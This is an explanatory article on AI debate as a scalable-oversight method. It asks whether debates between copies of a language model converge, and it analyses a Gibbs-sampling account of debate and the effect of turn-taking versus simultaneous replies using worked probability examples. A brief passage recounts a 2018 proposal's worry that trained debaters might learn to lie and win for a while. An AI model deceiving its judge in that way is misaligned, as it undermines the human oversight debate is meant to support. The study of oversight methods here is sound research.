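# Does a debate between copies of an AI model converge?

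## What is a debate between copies, and what would it mean for it to converge?

In AI research, debate is a method in which AI systems argue with each other so that someone who knows less than they do can tell which answer to believe. Usually, two copies of one language model (a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next) take opposite sides of a question, and a judge, human or machine, reads the exchange and decides which side is right. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, as in many other experiments, the two debaters are the same model given different instructions. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the search for ways people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

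A debate between copies of a model could continue indefinitely, so it matters whether it settles. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that it does, because they equated the exchange with a standard procedure for drawing random samples. The value of that conclusion depends on what counts as a debate and what exactly settles, both of which the literature defines loosely.

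### The 2018 proposal

The idea goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which starts from a limit on human supervision. People can train a system by showing it how to do a task or, if they can't do the task themselves, by rating the results. For some tasks they can do neither, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second system of equal ability could point out the flaw, the first could dispute the objection, and the two could continue until they reach a point simple enough for a person to check.

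They turned this into a game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks the one who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The approach depends on what they call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they use experiments to test whether it holds in a particular setting.

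Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers to show how debate could help a weak judge. One debater states how many primes there are below some enormous number, too many for the judge to count. The debater must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half, and the process repeats until the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge can test. A range of a billion numbers takes about thirty splits. In general, if both sides play perfectly, a judge capable only of quick checks can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They offer this as an analogy and do not expect real models to achieve this much.

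Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* recounts that language models were too weak in 2018 for a real test of debate, so the one experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. A judge network that saw six random pixels of a picture named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%.

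Although the experiment forced one debater to lie, the proposal itself allows both agents to give the same answer, and its designers hoped that training would make both honest. Many later experimenters have instead told each debater which side to argue.

### Three formats with one name

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies of debate among language models and found no widely accepted definition. Some researchers require the participants to reach a common answer, some explicitly do not, and some put a judge in charge. Three formats matter here, and they differ in what could converge.

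The later format closest to the 2018 game is debate with fixed opposing sides and a judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge had not read. The debaters, who could not change sides, each made one new argument of at most 150 words in each of three rounds, and the judge then chose an answer based on the transcript.

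Consensus debate has no sides and usually no judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question independently, showed each copy the others' answers, and asked it to update its own. One problem asked for the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy first answered 225 and the other 595. After reading each other's work, the first changed its answer to 560 and the second kept 595. A round later, both gave 595, which is correct. Full agreement is not always necessary. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), a majority vote after the last round decides the answer.

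The sampling theory of Qiu and colleagues describes a simpler procedure than either. One copy answers the question "Why is P correct?" about a proposition P, and the other answers "Why is P incorrect?". Each copy then repeatedly rewrites its argument in response to its opponent's current one. The procedure has no judge and no reward, and it produces a pair of arguments, whereas the other formats produce an answer. Qiu and colleagues cite the experiments of Du and of Khan as evidence that debate works, but neither team ran this procedure. Du's copies had no sides to defend, and Khan's debaters wrote for a judge and could see all the earlier rounds. A theorem about Qiu and colleagues' procedure therefore needs further argument before it applies to those experiments.

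### Speaking in turn and speaking at once

The formats also differ in timing. In a sequential update, the debaters take turns, each answering the other's latest argument. In a synchronous update, both speak at once, so each answers what the other said in the previous round. Here is a short invented debate, run both ways, on whether a town should close its high street to cars.

| | Sequential update | Synchronous update |
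|---|---|---|
| Round 1, for | Cars will injure fewer people. | Cars will injure fewer people. |
| Round 1, against | The cars will only move to the road by the school. | Shops will lose the customers who drive. |
| Round 2, for | A barrier can close that road in school hours. | Most customers already come on foot. |
| Round 2, against | Then ambulances will have no way through. | The cars will only move to the road by the school. |

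In the sequential version, each debater replies to the argument just before. In the synchronous version, the debaters write their opening arguments without seeing each other's, so the objection about the school arrives one round late, when the copy in favour is already talking about shops. This creates two parallel conversations, one about safety and one about trade, and the debaters switch between them every round. The two arguments in a single round (a same-round pair) may therefore be unrelated, while an argument and the reply to it in the next round (a staggered pair) are related.

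Researchers have used both turn-taking and simultaneous statements. Irving and colleagues had their agents take turns. They considered simultaneous statements as a way to remove any advantage in going first or second, though this might make the game noisier or harder to learn. Khan and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, ran consensus debates about everyday moral dilemmas with each kind of timing, though between different models rather than copies of one. The Anthropic update used an extreme version of simultaneous debate in which each debater wrote against an imagined opponent and never saw the other's argument, so the debaters could not converge through exchange.

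### A debate as a random process

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. For an argument a in favour of the proposition and an argument b against it, p(a, b) is the model's joint probability for the pair, and p(b | a) is the conditional probability that the model produces b when a is already in its context.

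Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that each side of the high-street debate has only two arguments, one about safety and one about trade, with these joint probabilities:

| | Against: safety | Against: trade |
|---|---|---|
| For: safety | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| For: trade | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The copy in favour argues from safety in half of all pairs (0.4 + 0.1), and both copies do so in 0.4 of all pairs. A safety argument therefore gets a safety reply with probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and a reply that changes the subject with probability 0.2. The table is symmetrical, so the same probabilities of keeping or changing the subject apply to every reply by either copy.

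If the copies speak in turn, each drawing its argument with these probabilities and looking only at the opponent's latest one, the debate is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present state. If the copy in favour opens with safety, its chance of arguing safety again in round 2 is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The first term is the chance that neither copy changes the subject, and the second is the chance that both do. The chance of arguing safety is about 0.56 in round 3 and about 0.52 in round 4, and it keeps falling towards one half as the opening loses its influence.

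Meanwhile the probabilities of the four possible pairs approach the four numbers in the table, and once they reach those numbers they stay there. For example, half of all debates then have a safety argument in favour, and four fifths of those get a safety reply, so the probability of that pair is again 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A distribution that a random process leaves unchanged from one step to the next is a stationary distribution of the process.

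Gibbs sampling, which Stuart and Donald Geman described in 1984, uses this behaviour to sample from a complicated joint distribution when a statistician can draw only one part of it at a time. The statistician starts with any values and keeps redrawing each part, given the current values of the others. After enough rounds the samples follow the joint distribution, provided that the process can get from any possible combination to any other. The two copies in the example did the same thing, each using only the row or column for its opponent's last argument.

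### Five things that could settle

"The debate converged" can mean at least five things:

- The text stops changing: both copies repeat, word for word, what they argued in the round before.
- The distribution over argument pairs stops changing: across thousands of runs of the high-street debate, round 21 shows the same mix of pairs as round 20.
- The copies agree: both copies working on the treasure chest answer 595.
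- The judge's verdict stops changing: a reader who favours closing the street after round 3 still favours it after every later round.
- The debaters' trained strategies stop changing: further training no longer alters how the model argues.

Qiu and colleagues' result is about the distribution over argument pairs, and it implies little about the text of a debate. In the high-street example, the mix of pairs has almost stopped changing by round 20, but each debate still changes the subject at one reply in five and always will. Someone reading a single transcript would therefore see no sign of convergence.

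A text that has stopped changing may only reflect where the debate began. In the simplest version of an example from Qiu and colleagues, people who put mayonnaise on burgers always dip their fries in it too, and people who dip their fries in it always put it on burgers. A sampler that starts with mayonnaise therefore stays with it, while one that starts with mustard and ketchup moves among the other sauces without ever reaching mayonnaise. This violates Gibbs sampling's condition that the process can get from every combination to every other, so staying on one combination is no evidence that the sampler has found the joint distribution.

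Copies assigned fixed sides cannot agree without breaking their instructions, though their arguments or the judge's verdict may still settle. Copies in a consensus debate may agree on a number but still word their reasons differently each time. Du and colleagues note that nothing guarantees agreement, even though their models tended to reach it, and that prompts which made the copies more "stubborn" lengthened the debates. How soon the copies agree therefore depends partly on how the experimenter words the prompt. Whether an experiment records agreement also depends on how many rounds it allows. Sachdeva and van Nuenen stopped each debate at consensus or after four rounds, and some pairs of models still disagreed at the limit.

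An overseer would naturally watch the judge's verdict, which changes repeatedly in an example from Irving and colleagues. Two agents debate where to go on vacation. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer. The first agent then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge leans toward Alaska until the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may feel certain after any of these statements, so Irving and colleagues would end the debate only when an agent resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. If new statements still change the verdict at the end of a debate, they write, the method is not working, and experimenters can check for this by asking for the judge's opinion during the debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*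 (2023) had judges give probabilities, which would reveal smaller changes than a choice of winner.

A judge's verdict can keep changing even after the distribution of arguments has become stationary. In the high-street debate, a reader who favours the closure whenever the latest exchange is about safety, and opposes it whenever the latest exchange is about trade, will change sides indefinitely. Conversely, a judge who weighs arguments by their own prior beliefs, a human tendency that worried Irving and colleagues, may reach a fixed verdict in the first round while the debaters are still finding new things to say.

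Convergence in text, distribution, agreement or verdict concerns a model that stays the same while it debates. Training changes the model from one debate to the next, and it can cycle instead of converging. Irving and colleagues describe how this might happen. Both agents learn to be honest and to expose lies, then forget how to expose them because neither is lying any more. One of them then returns to lying and wins for a while. The judge could be certain of the verdict in every debate while training continues to cycle.

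## In what sense is such a debate a sampling procedure?

The high-street debate was Gibbs sampling by construction, because both copies used one table of joint probabilities. A real language model has no such table. It receives a prompt and produces an argument, and the two copies receive different prompts. In a theory released in January 2026, Qiu and colleagues replace the table with an assumption that the model's answers to different prompts all fit one joint distribution. Under that assumption, a short proof shows that a debate converges if the copies take turns.

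### From a language model to a table

Qiu and colleagues start from what they call a learning system, which has four parts:

- The contexts are the questions that the model has to answer. A debate has two, "Why is P correct?" and "Why is P incorrect?".
- The behaviours are the possible answers, of which there are finitely many. Each belongs to exactly one context.
- The policies are collections of answers that the model has already seen, starting with the empty collection. The order in which answers join a collection makes no difference (in algebra, the policies form a commutative monoid).
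- The inference function gives every possible answer a probability, for each policy and each context. For a language model, this is the probability of the answer when the prompt contains the earlier answers and the question.

The inference function must also satisfy the chain rule condition: the model gives two answers the same joint probability whichever comes first. For a debate, this means that

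p(a) × p(b | a) = p(b) × p(a | b).

Here p(a) is the probability of a when the prompt contains only the question, and p(b) is the same for b.

In ordinary probability theory the two sides are always equal, because both are p(a, b). For a language model the equation is an assumption, since the four numbers come from four different prompts. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to a on its own and 0.8 to b as a reply to a, but 0.5 to b on its own and 0.6 to a as a reply to b. The pair then has probability 0.4 in one order and 0.3 in the other, and no single joint distribution could produce both. Qiu and colleagues treat the condition as an approximation for real models and leave open how accurate the approximation is.

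Where the condition holds, p(a, b) has one value, and the coherence of the pair is its logarithm:

log2 p(a, b) = log2 p(a) + log2 p(b | a).

With more than two contexts, coherence is a longer sum of the same kind, in which each answer's probability depends on the answers before it. Coherence is never above zero. A pair of answers with a probability of one eighth has a coherence of −3, and an ideal code would need three bits to write it down. The most coherent pair therefore has the shortest description.

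The target distribution, here called q, raises these joint probabilities to the power β, the inverse temperature, and rescales them to sum to one:

q(a, b) = p(a, b)^β / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(a, b)^β over all pairs. At β = 1 the target is the model's own joint distribution. A higher β widens the gap between likely and unlikely pairs. In the high-street debate, β = 2 raises the probability of each pair that stays on one subject from 0.4 to about 0.47, and lowers that of each mismatched pair from 0.1 to about 0.03.

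During the debate, each copy applies the same exponent β when it responds to an argument a, drawing a reply b with probability proportional to p(b | a)^β. The exponent acts on the probability of the whole reply, unlike a chatbot's temperature setting, which reweights one word at a time.

### Why the debate converges when the copies speak in turn

The proof has three steps. The first shows that a reply, which a copy draws using only its opponent's latest argument, is also a draw from the target's own conditional distribution. When the copy against the proposition reads a, it produces b with probability

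p(b | a)^β / Σ p(b′ | a)^β,

where the sum runs over every possible reply b′. Since p(b | a) = p(a, b) / p(a), the factor 1 / p(a)^β appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. What remains is

p(a, b)^β / Σ p(a, b′)^β = q(b | a).

The same calculation for the copy in favour gives q(a | b), provided that p(a | b) = p(a, b) / p(b) with the same joint probability as before. The proof needs the chain rule condition here because, without it, the two copies could be sampling from the conditionals of two different tables.

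The second step shows that a reply leaves the target unchanged. Suppose that the current pair (a, b) already follows q. The copy against the proposition discards b and draws a new reply b′ from q(b′ | a). To find the probability of the new pair, add up all the ways of arriving at it:

Σ q(a, b) × q(b′ | a) = q(a) × q(b′ | a) = q(a, b′).

The sum runs over the discarded argument b, and q(a) is the total probability of a under the target. The new pair follows q, as the old one did. By symmetry, the same is true when the copy in favour replies, so the target is a stationary distribution of the whole debate. *Energy-based models for inverse imaging problems* (Habring, Holler and colleagues, 2025) gives this proof for Gibbs sampling in general, with integrals in place of the sums.

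A stationary distribution is only useful if the debate converges to it from other starting points, and the third step shows that it does if every pair has a positive probability. One round can then lead from any pair to any other, because the copy in favour has some chance of producing any given argument and its opponent has some chance of producing any given reply. If we choose one pair as a meeting point, there is some δ > 0 such that every round reaches it with probability at least δ, wherever the round began, because there are finitely many pairs.

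The next step is to compare a debate that starts from any pair with one whose starting pair is drawn from the target. Their random draws can be linked so that, in each round, both land on the meeting point with probability at least δ. Once they have met, they use the same draws and stay together. The chance that they are still apart after n rounds is therefore at most (1 − δ)^n, which shrinks to zero. By the second step of the proof, the debate that started from the target follows it in every round, so the distribution of the other debate must approach the target. The target is also the only stationary distribution, because a debate started from any other would have to keep that distribution while also approaching the target. For real texts δ may be tiny, so the proof gives no useful estimate of how soon a debate settles.

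Qiu and colleagues prove convergence for a slightly different procedure. In their Theorem 4.2, each step picks one context at random and redraws the answer to it, as though a coin toss decided which copy speaks next. Their proof uses detailed balance, a condition under which, once the process is stationary, it moves from one pair to another exactly as often as it moves back. With a coin toss and two contexts, the frequency of a move from (a, b) to (a, b′) is

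½ × q(a, b) × q(b′ | a) = ½ × q(a, b) × q(a, b′) / q(a),

and exchanging b and b′ makes no difference. The theorem then concerns a pair picked at a random moment of a very long run.

Copies that take turns do not satisfy detailed balance over a full round. Suppose the high-street debate has settled at β = 1 and the copy in favour speaks first in each round. Then 6.4% of all rounds go from two safety arguments to safety against trade (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.2), but only 1.6% go back (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8). Other moves offset this difference, so the overall mix stays the same. The proof must therefore use the second step above instead of detailed balance.

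The order of speaking can matter more than this. In Qiu and colleagues' pseudocode for debate, both copies answer at the same time, so the second step fails for the two answers in the same round.

According to the account Qiu and colleagues later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, their contributions are the learning system and the idea that debate and other methods of self-improvement are ways of raising coherence. They claim no novelty for the sampler or the theorem.

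### What the later rounds are for

At β = 1, Gibbs sampling is unnecessary for a language model that meets the chain rule condition, because the model can sample a whole pair directly. The copy in favour draws its opening argument a from p(a), and the copy against draws its reply b from p(b | a). After this single reply, the pair has probability p(a) × p(b | a) = p(a, b), which is exactly the target.

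*The Recycling Gibbs Sampler for Efficient Learning* (Martino, Elvira and Camps-Valls, 2016) calls this way of drawing a pair the chain rule method, and notes that a two-variable Gibbs sampler is equivalent to it once converged. A second round of debate therefore replaces one exact sample with another that depends on the first and is no better.

The high-street debate took several rounds to settle only because the copy in favour always opened with safety. If it had opened with safety half the time and trade the other half, in line with its own probabilities, the first exchange would already have matched the table.

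Qiu and colleagues prove a similar result for what they call simple bootstrap, in which a model answers questions in sequence, conditioning each answer on all the earlier ones. At β = 1 the answers follow the target exactly, and for β close to 1 the error is at most proportional to |β − 1|. With two contexts, simple bootstrap consists of an opening argument and one reply.

More rounds can therefore improve the sample only if β differs from 1 or one of the conditions fails, for instance because a person wrote the opening argument. The interesting case is β above 1. The opening argument then has a probability proportional to p(a)^β, whereas under the target its probability is proportional to

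Σ p(a, b)^β = p(a)^β × Σ p(b | a)^β,

where both sums run over all replies b. The extra factor, Σ p(b | a)^β, measures how predictable the reply is. It equals 1 if the argument has only one possible reply. If two replies are equally likely, it falls to one eighth at β = 4.

Later rounds shift the debate towards arguments that have a predictable answer, so they favour an argument with one standard rebuttal over an equally common argument that people might answer in a dozen ways. The quality of the rebuttal matters only through its effect on the rebuttal's probability.

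### The sauces example

The full version of Qiu and colleagues' sauces example gives numbers for this. The choices for burgers and fries represent the two arguments, and ε is a small probability for combinations that almost nobody chooses.

| | Burger: mayonnaise | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayonnaise | 0.3 | ε | ε |
| Fries: ketchup | ε | 0.175 − ε | 0.175 − ε |
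| Fries: other | ε | 0.175 − ε | 0.175 − ε |

When ε is close to zero, mayonnaise is the least popular choice for either food on its own, at about 30% against 35% for each alternative. But mayonnaise on both is still the most likely combination, with a coherence of log2 0.3, or about −1.74, compared with about −2.51 for mustard with ketchup.

Suppose that the sampler starts with the burger and that β = 4. The opening choice is mayonnaise with probability 0.3^4 / (0.3^4 + 2 × 0.35^4), or about 21%, and the choice for the fries is then almost certain to match. Under the target, mayonnaise on both has probability 0.3^4 / (0.3^4 + 4 × 0.175^4), or about 68%. The gap between these figures is the work left for the later rounds, and it grows with β:

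| β | Mayonnaise on both, after one exchange | Mayonnaise on both, under the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 27% | 42% |
| 4 | 21% | 68% |
| 8 | 13% | 95% |

At first, a higher β moves the sampler away from the most coherent pair, because the opening choice depends only on how popular each sauce is for burgers, and raising β exaggerates the other sauces' small lead over mayonnaise. The target also depends on how well the two choices predict each other. Someone who has mayonnaise on a burger will almost certainly have it on fries, while someone who has mustard may choose either of two sauces, so at β = 4 this predictability favours mayonnaise by eight to one.

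The later rounds eventually close the gap only if ε is positive. However small ε is, the sampler then sometimes crosses from one group of sauces to the other, and the share of runs with mayonnaise on both eventually approaches 68%. If ε is exactly zero, as in the simplest version of the example, no run ever crosses, so the share is still 21% after a million rounds. The theorem applies only to the table with positive ε, even though the two tables may be indistinguishable in practice.

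### A game of common interest

As β grows, the target concentrates on the most coherent pair, and in the limit that pair has all the probability (if several pairs tie, they share it equally). A debate at high β is therefore a way to search for that pair. Qiu and colleagues call this search coherence optimization. They use sampling because no one could compare every possible pair of texts, and because sampling already works in simulated annealing, a search method that raises β gradually.

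Qiu and colleagues describe the most coherent pair as a "reflective equilibrium", the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state people reach when they revise their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree. In their reading, each argument in that pair already contains a rebuttal of the other.

The most coherent pair of arguments is defined as the most probable one, and each extra word either lowers that probability or leaves it unchanged. A short, familiar argument with a short, familiar reply will therefore tend to be more coherent in this sense than a long exchange in which each side has answered the other's objections. Coherence also doesn't guarantee that either argument is true.

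The search can also be interpreted as a game in which two players each choose an argument and both receive a payoff equal to the coherence of the resulting pair, log2 p(a, b). If one player has chosen a, the other does best by choosing the b with the highest joint probability. Since a is fixed, this is also the most likely reply to a.

A copy that draws its reply with probability proportional to p(a, b)^β usually makes a good choice and sometimes a worse one. A reply whose payoff is one bit lower is 2^β times less likely to be drawn. Game theorists call this a noisy best response, and they call a game in which the players always receive the same payoff a game of common interest.

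The debaters in this model are opponents only in their prompts, and both raise the same payoff. In Irving and colleagues' zero-sum game, a debater would gain from an argument that left its opponent with no plausible reply. In this model, such an argument has a low joint probability with every reply, so it lowers the payoff for both debaters.

The game also shows why noise is useful. Without it, copies that speak in turn would never reduce their coherence, but they could get stuck at a pair that neither can improve alone. Mustard with ketchup is such a pair when ε is small. Switching both the burger and the fries to mayonnaise would produce the best pair, but switching only one produces a very unlikely combination. Noise lets the sampler pass through that combination. Raising β concentrates the target more strongly on the best pair but makes these moves rarer, so it can also make the best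 pair harder to reach.

### Two related results about learning and naming

Griffiths and Kalish found a sampling algorithm in an exchange between agents before Qiu and colleagues did. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007), they studied how a language changes as each generation learns it from the one before. A learner hears some sentences, infers which language produced them, and speaks new sentences for the next learner to hear.

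In their model, each learner starts with a prior probability for each possible language and uses the sentences to update these probabilities by Bayes' rule. If the learner then draws a language at random from the updated probabilities, the process is Gibbs sampling. It alternates between drawing a language given some sentences and drawing sentences given a language, just as a debate alternates between drawing a given b and drawing b given a.

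Griffiths and Kalish proved that the languages people speak eventually follow the prior if the chain has no "sinks", which are states it can enter but never leave. Mayonnaise on both foods is a sink when ε is zero. The sentences that the first learner heard affect the next few learners and then stop mattering, because every learner applies the prior again.

Correspondingly, in a debate at β = 1, the arguments in favour eventually follow p(a). Whatever opening a person chooses, the copy arguing in favour ends up making each argument as often as it would have with no opponent.

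The outcome changes when the learners always choose the most probable language instead of drawing one at random. Griffiths and Kalish showed that the process then corresponds to a variant of expectation-maximization, a standard method of statistical estimation, and that the result also depends on how much information passes between generations. How an agent turns probabilities into a choice matters in a debate too, where raising β makes the distribution more concentrated than the model's own.

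The assumptions are less secure for language models than for Griffiths and Kalish's learners. Those learners use Bayes' rule and know accurately how speakers produce sentences, so their two kinds of draw automatically fit one joint distribution. For language models, we have to assume this fit, and the chain rule condition is that assumption.

The other result, from *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2022), concerns two agents that develop a shared vocabulary while looking at the same object from different viewpoints. The speaker proposes a name that fits its own view. The listener compares how well the proposed name and its current name fit what it sees. If the new name fits at least as well, the listener accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the new name's fit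 to the current name's, so a name that fits half as well has a 50% chance of acceptance. The agents then swap roles.

Taniguchi and colleagues proved that this game is a case of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which proposes random changes and accepts or rejects each one so that the samples follow a chosen distribution. Gibbs sampling is the special case that accepts every proposal. *Symbol Emergence as an Interpersonal Multimodal Categorization* (2019) had already established the link for an earlier version of the game, and *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (2023) extended it to larger groups, where the sampling is approximate.

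The agents in the naming game don't have to take turns, because the proof still works if one always proposes and the other always judges. This doesn't justify having both copies speak at once in a debate. In the naming game, the agents have only one name to settle, and the listener's test corrects for the speaker's one-sided view. Because a debate has two arguments and lacks this test, it depends on each copy replying to the right argument.

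The naming game also differs from a debate between copies because it combines two agents' views, which neither agent could see in full. In *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model* (2026), which uses the same game, the target is approximately the product of the two agents' separate distributions over the shared sign. If one agent gives "apple" 0.6 and "pear" 0.4, and the other gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the products are 0.18 and 0.28, so "pear" ends up with about 61% after normalization. In a debate between copies, both sides come from one model, so the target depends only on that model and on β, and extra rounds add no outside evidence.

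## Does it matter whether the copies answer in turn or at the same time?

The timing affects how the two arguments in a round are related. If the copies speak in turn, the pair of arguments approaches the target distribution. If they speak at once, the distribution of each copy's arguments still converges, but the two arguments in a round become as unrelated as arguments from two separate debates. Qiu and colleagues state in Proposition 4.4 that debate converges, and whether this is true depends on which timing their pseudocode describes.

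### Two readings of the pseudocode

Proposition 4.4 calls debate "a synchronous variant of Gibbs Sampling" and concludes that the pair of arguments converges to the target. The pseudocode, Algorithm 3, starts with an opening argument a₀ from the copy in favour. Each round then has two draws:

- The copy against the proposition draws bₜ₊₁ in reply to aₜ.
- The copy in favour draws aₜ₊₁ in reply to bₜ.

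Both copies answer an argument from the previous round, so they update synchronously. However, the procedure can't run exactly as printed, because in the first round the copy in favour has to answer b₀, its opponent's opening argument, and no line of the algorithm generates it.

Either of two small changes would fix this. Adding a line that draws b₀ would make the debate synchronous. Having the copy in favour answer bₜ₊₁, the argument its opponent has just written, would make the debate sequential and remove the need for b₀.

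The paper's use of "synchronous" and its printed indices favour simultaneous replies, but the missing opening argument favours turn-taking, as does the main text, where each debater answers the opponent's current argument. In the appendix, Qiu and colleagues explain that each party in their variant answers the other's latest message instead of the second-to-latest. This also fits turn-taking better, because once the opponent has written bₜ₊₁, bₜ is its second-to-latest message. They add that the proof of their convergence theorem is "agnostic to this difference", and they kept both the pseudocode and this remark when they revised the paper.

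The proposition holds if the copies take turns, by the proof in the previous section. It fails for same-round pairs when the copies answer simultaneously, except in the uninteresting case where the target already makes the two sides independent. The error doesn't affect the convergence theorem, because its algorithm redraws only one answer at a time.

### Two conversations that never meet

To see why simultaneous replies cause trouble, write down which argument answers which, with the openings as round 0:

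a₀ → b₁ → a₂ → b₃ → …

b₀ → a₁ → b₂ → a₃ → …

Each line is a sequential debate, in which every argument answers the one before it. The arguments in one line don't depend on those in the other, apart from any connection between the two openings. But each round consists of one argument from each line, so round 2 is a₂ from the upper line and b₂ from the lower.

Both lines converge, because both are sequential debates. In the long run the copy in favour makes the argument a with probability q(a), its total probability under the target, and the copy against makes the argument b with probability q(b). Since the lines are independent once the openings are in place, the probability that a and b appear in the same round approaches

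q(a) × q(b).

Statisticians call this distribution the product of the marginals. It differs from q(a, b) whenever one side's argument has any bearing on the other's.

A short calculation confirms the result. Suppose that the current pair already follows the product of the marginals, and both copies now reply. The probability of the new pair (a′, b′) is

Σ q(a) × q(b) × q(a′ | b) × q(b′ | a),

where the sum runs over all old pairs. The new argument in favour depends only on b and the new argument against only on a, so the sum splits into two:

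[Σ q(b) × q(a′ | b)] × [Σ q(a) × q(b′ | a)] = q(a′) × q(b′).

Simultaneous replies therefore leave the product of the marginals unchanged. If every pair has positive probability, this product is also the only stationary distribution, for the same reason that the target was the only one when the copies took turns.

A staggered pair behaves differently, because an argument and its reply are neighbours in the same line. The probability that the copy in favour argues a in round t and its opponent answers with b in round t + 1 is the probability of a in round t, multiplied by q(b | a). This approaches

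q(a) × q(b | a) = q(a, b),

which is the target. A synchronous debate does produce the samples that Proposition 4.4 promises, but each sample is spread over two rounds.

The proof of the convergence theorem doesn't carry over because it uses detailed balance, and Qiu and colleagues check that condition only for moves that change one argument. When both copies reply at once, both arguments can change. In fact a synchronous debate satisfies detailed balance too, only with the other distribution. Under the product of the marginals, the frequency of a move from (a, b) to (a′, b′) is

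q(a) × q(b) × q(a′ | b) × q(b′ | a) = q(a′, b) × q(a, b′),

and exchanging the old pair with the new one leaves the right-hand side as it was. Someone who extended the original proof to moves that change both arguments would end up proving convergence to the product of the marginals.

### What the same-round pair loses

The gap between the two distributions has a standard measure, the mutual information:

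I = Σ q(a, b) × log2 [q(a, b) / (q(a) × q(b))].

Mutual information is the average number of bits that one side's argument provides about the other's, and it is zero only if the arguments are independent. In a synchronous debate, the mutual information between same-round arguments falls to zero no matter how closely the model links the two sides.

This is a serious loss by the standards of Qiu and colleagues, because their case for debate depends on each side anticipating the other. They point out that if two copies write their arguments separately, the argument in favour may contain a claim that the opponent can trivially refute. If the opponent instead replies to that argument, only the opponent has taken the other side into account. In a long synchronous debate, neither copy anticipates what the other writes in the same round.

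The timing does not change how often each argument is made, because q(a) is the same for both timings. Someone who only counted how often the copy in favour makes each argument could not tell a settled synchronous debate from a settled sequential one. To see the difference, they would have to read the two sides together, as a judge does.

Updating both choices at the same time can reduce coherence by an arbitrarily large amount. In the sauces example at β = 4, the target puts mayonnaise on both foods about 68% of the time and almost never on just one. If the sampler redraws both choices simultaneously, then in the long run each food gets mayonnaise 68% of the time, independently of the other. About 43% of same-round pairs (2 × 0.68 × 0.32) then have mayonnaise on one food and a different sauce on the other. Each of these combinations has probability ε in the original table, and therefore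 a coherence of log2 ε, so the average coherence of same-round pairs falls without limit as ε shrinks.

### An example with two topics

How quickly does the connection disappear? Take the high-street debate again, with a slightly stronger link between the topics:

| | Against: safety | Against: trade |
|---|---|---|
| For: safety | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| For: trade | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Each reply now stays on its opponent's topic with probability 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. If the copies speak in turn at β = 1, the second speaker in each round answers the argument just before it, so 90% of same-round pairs share a topic, starting with the first full exchange and whatever topic the opening speaker chose.

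Now let both copies reply at once, starting from a pair drawn from the target. If that pair matches, which has probability 0.9, the next pair matches when both copies keep to the topic they are answering or both change it. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the first pair doesn't match, the next pair matches only when exactly one copy changes topic, with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Altogether, the share of matching pairs after one round is

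0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756.

The debate started at exactly the distribution it was supposed to reach, but one round of simultaneous replies moved it away from it. After n rounds the share is ½ × (1 + 0.8^(2n + 1)), which approaches one half.

| Rounds after the openings | In turn | At once, openings from the target | At once, openings on different topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75.6% | 18.0% |
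| 2 | 90% | 66.4% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 90% | 60.5% | 36.9% |
| 5 | 90% | 54.3% | 44.6% |
| 10 | 90% | 50.5% | 49.4% |

In the last column, a person supplied the debate's openings and deliberately chose different topics. This debate improves with more rounds, while one that starts from the target gets worse, and both end at 50%. If the copies write their own openings without seeing each other's, the two lines are independent from the start, so same-round pairs match half the time in every round and there is no decline. An experimenter who measured only same-round pairs might correctly conclude that the debate had converged immediately, but it would have converged to the wrong distribution.

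In this example, the synchronous debate loses about 0.53 bits of mutual information. One choice between two topics can give at most one bit of information about another such choice.

### Why a higher β doesn't solve the problem

Raising β makes replies more predictable, so neighbours in the same line match more often. At β = 2, a reply keeps to its opponent's topic about 98.8% of the time, and the same share of pairs match under the target. But each side still argues from safety half the time and from trade half the time, so same-round pairs in a synchronous debate still match only 50% of the time in the long run. The lost mutual information therefore grows with β, reaching about 0.9 bits at β = 2 and approaching one bit as β rises further.

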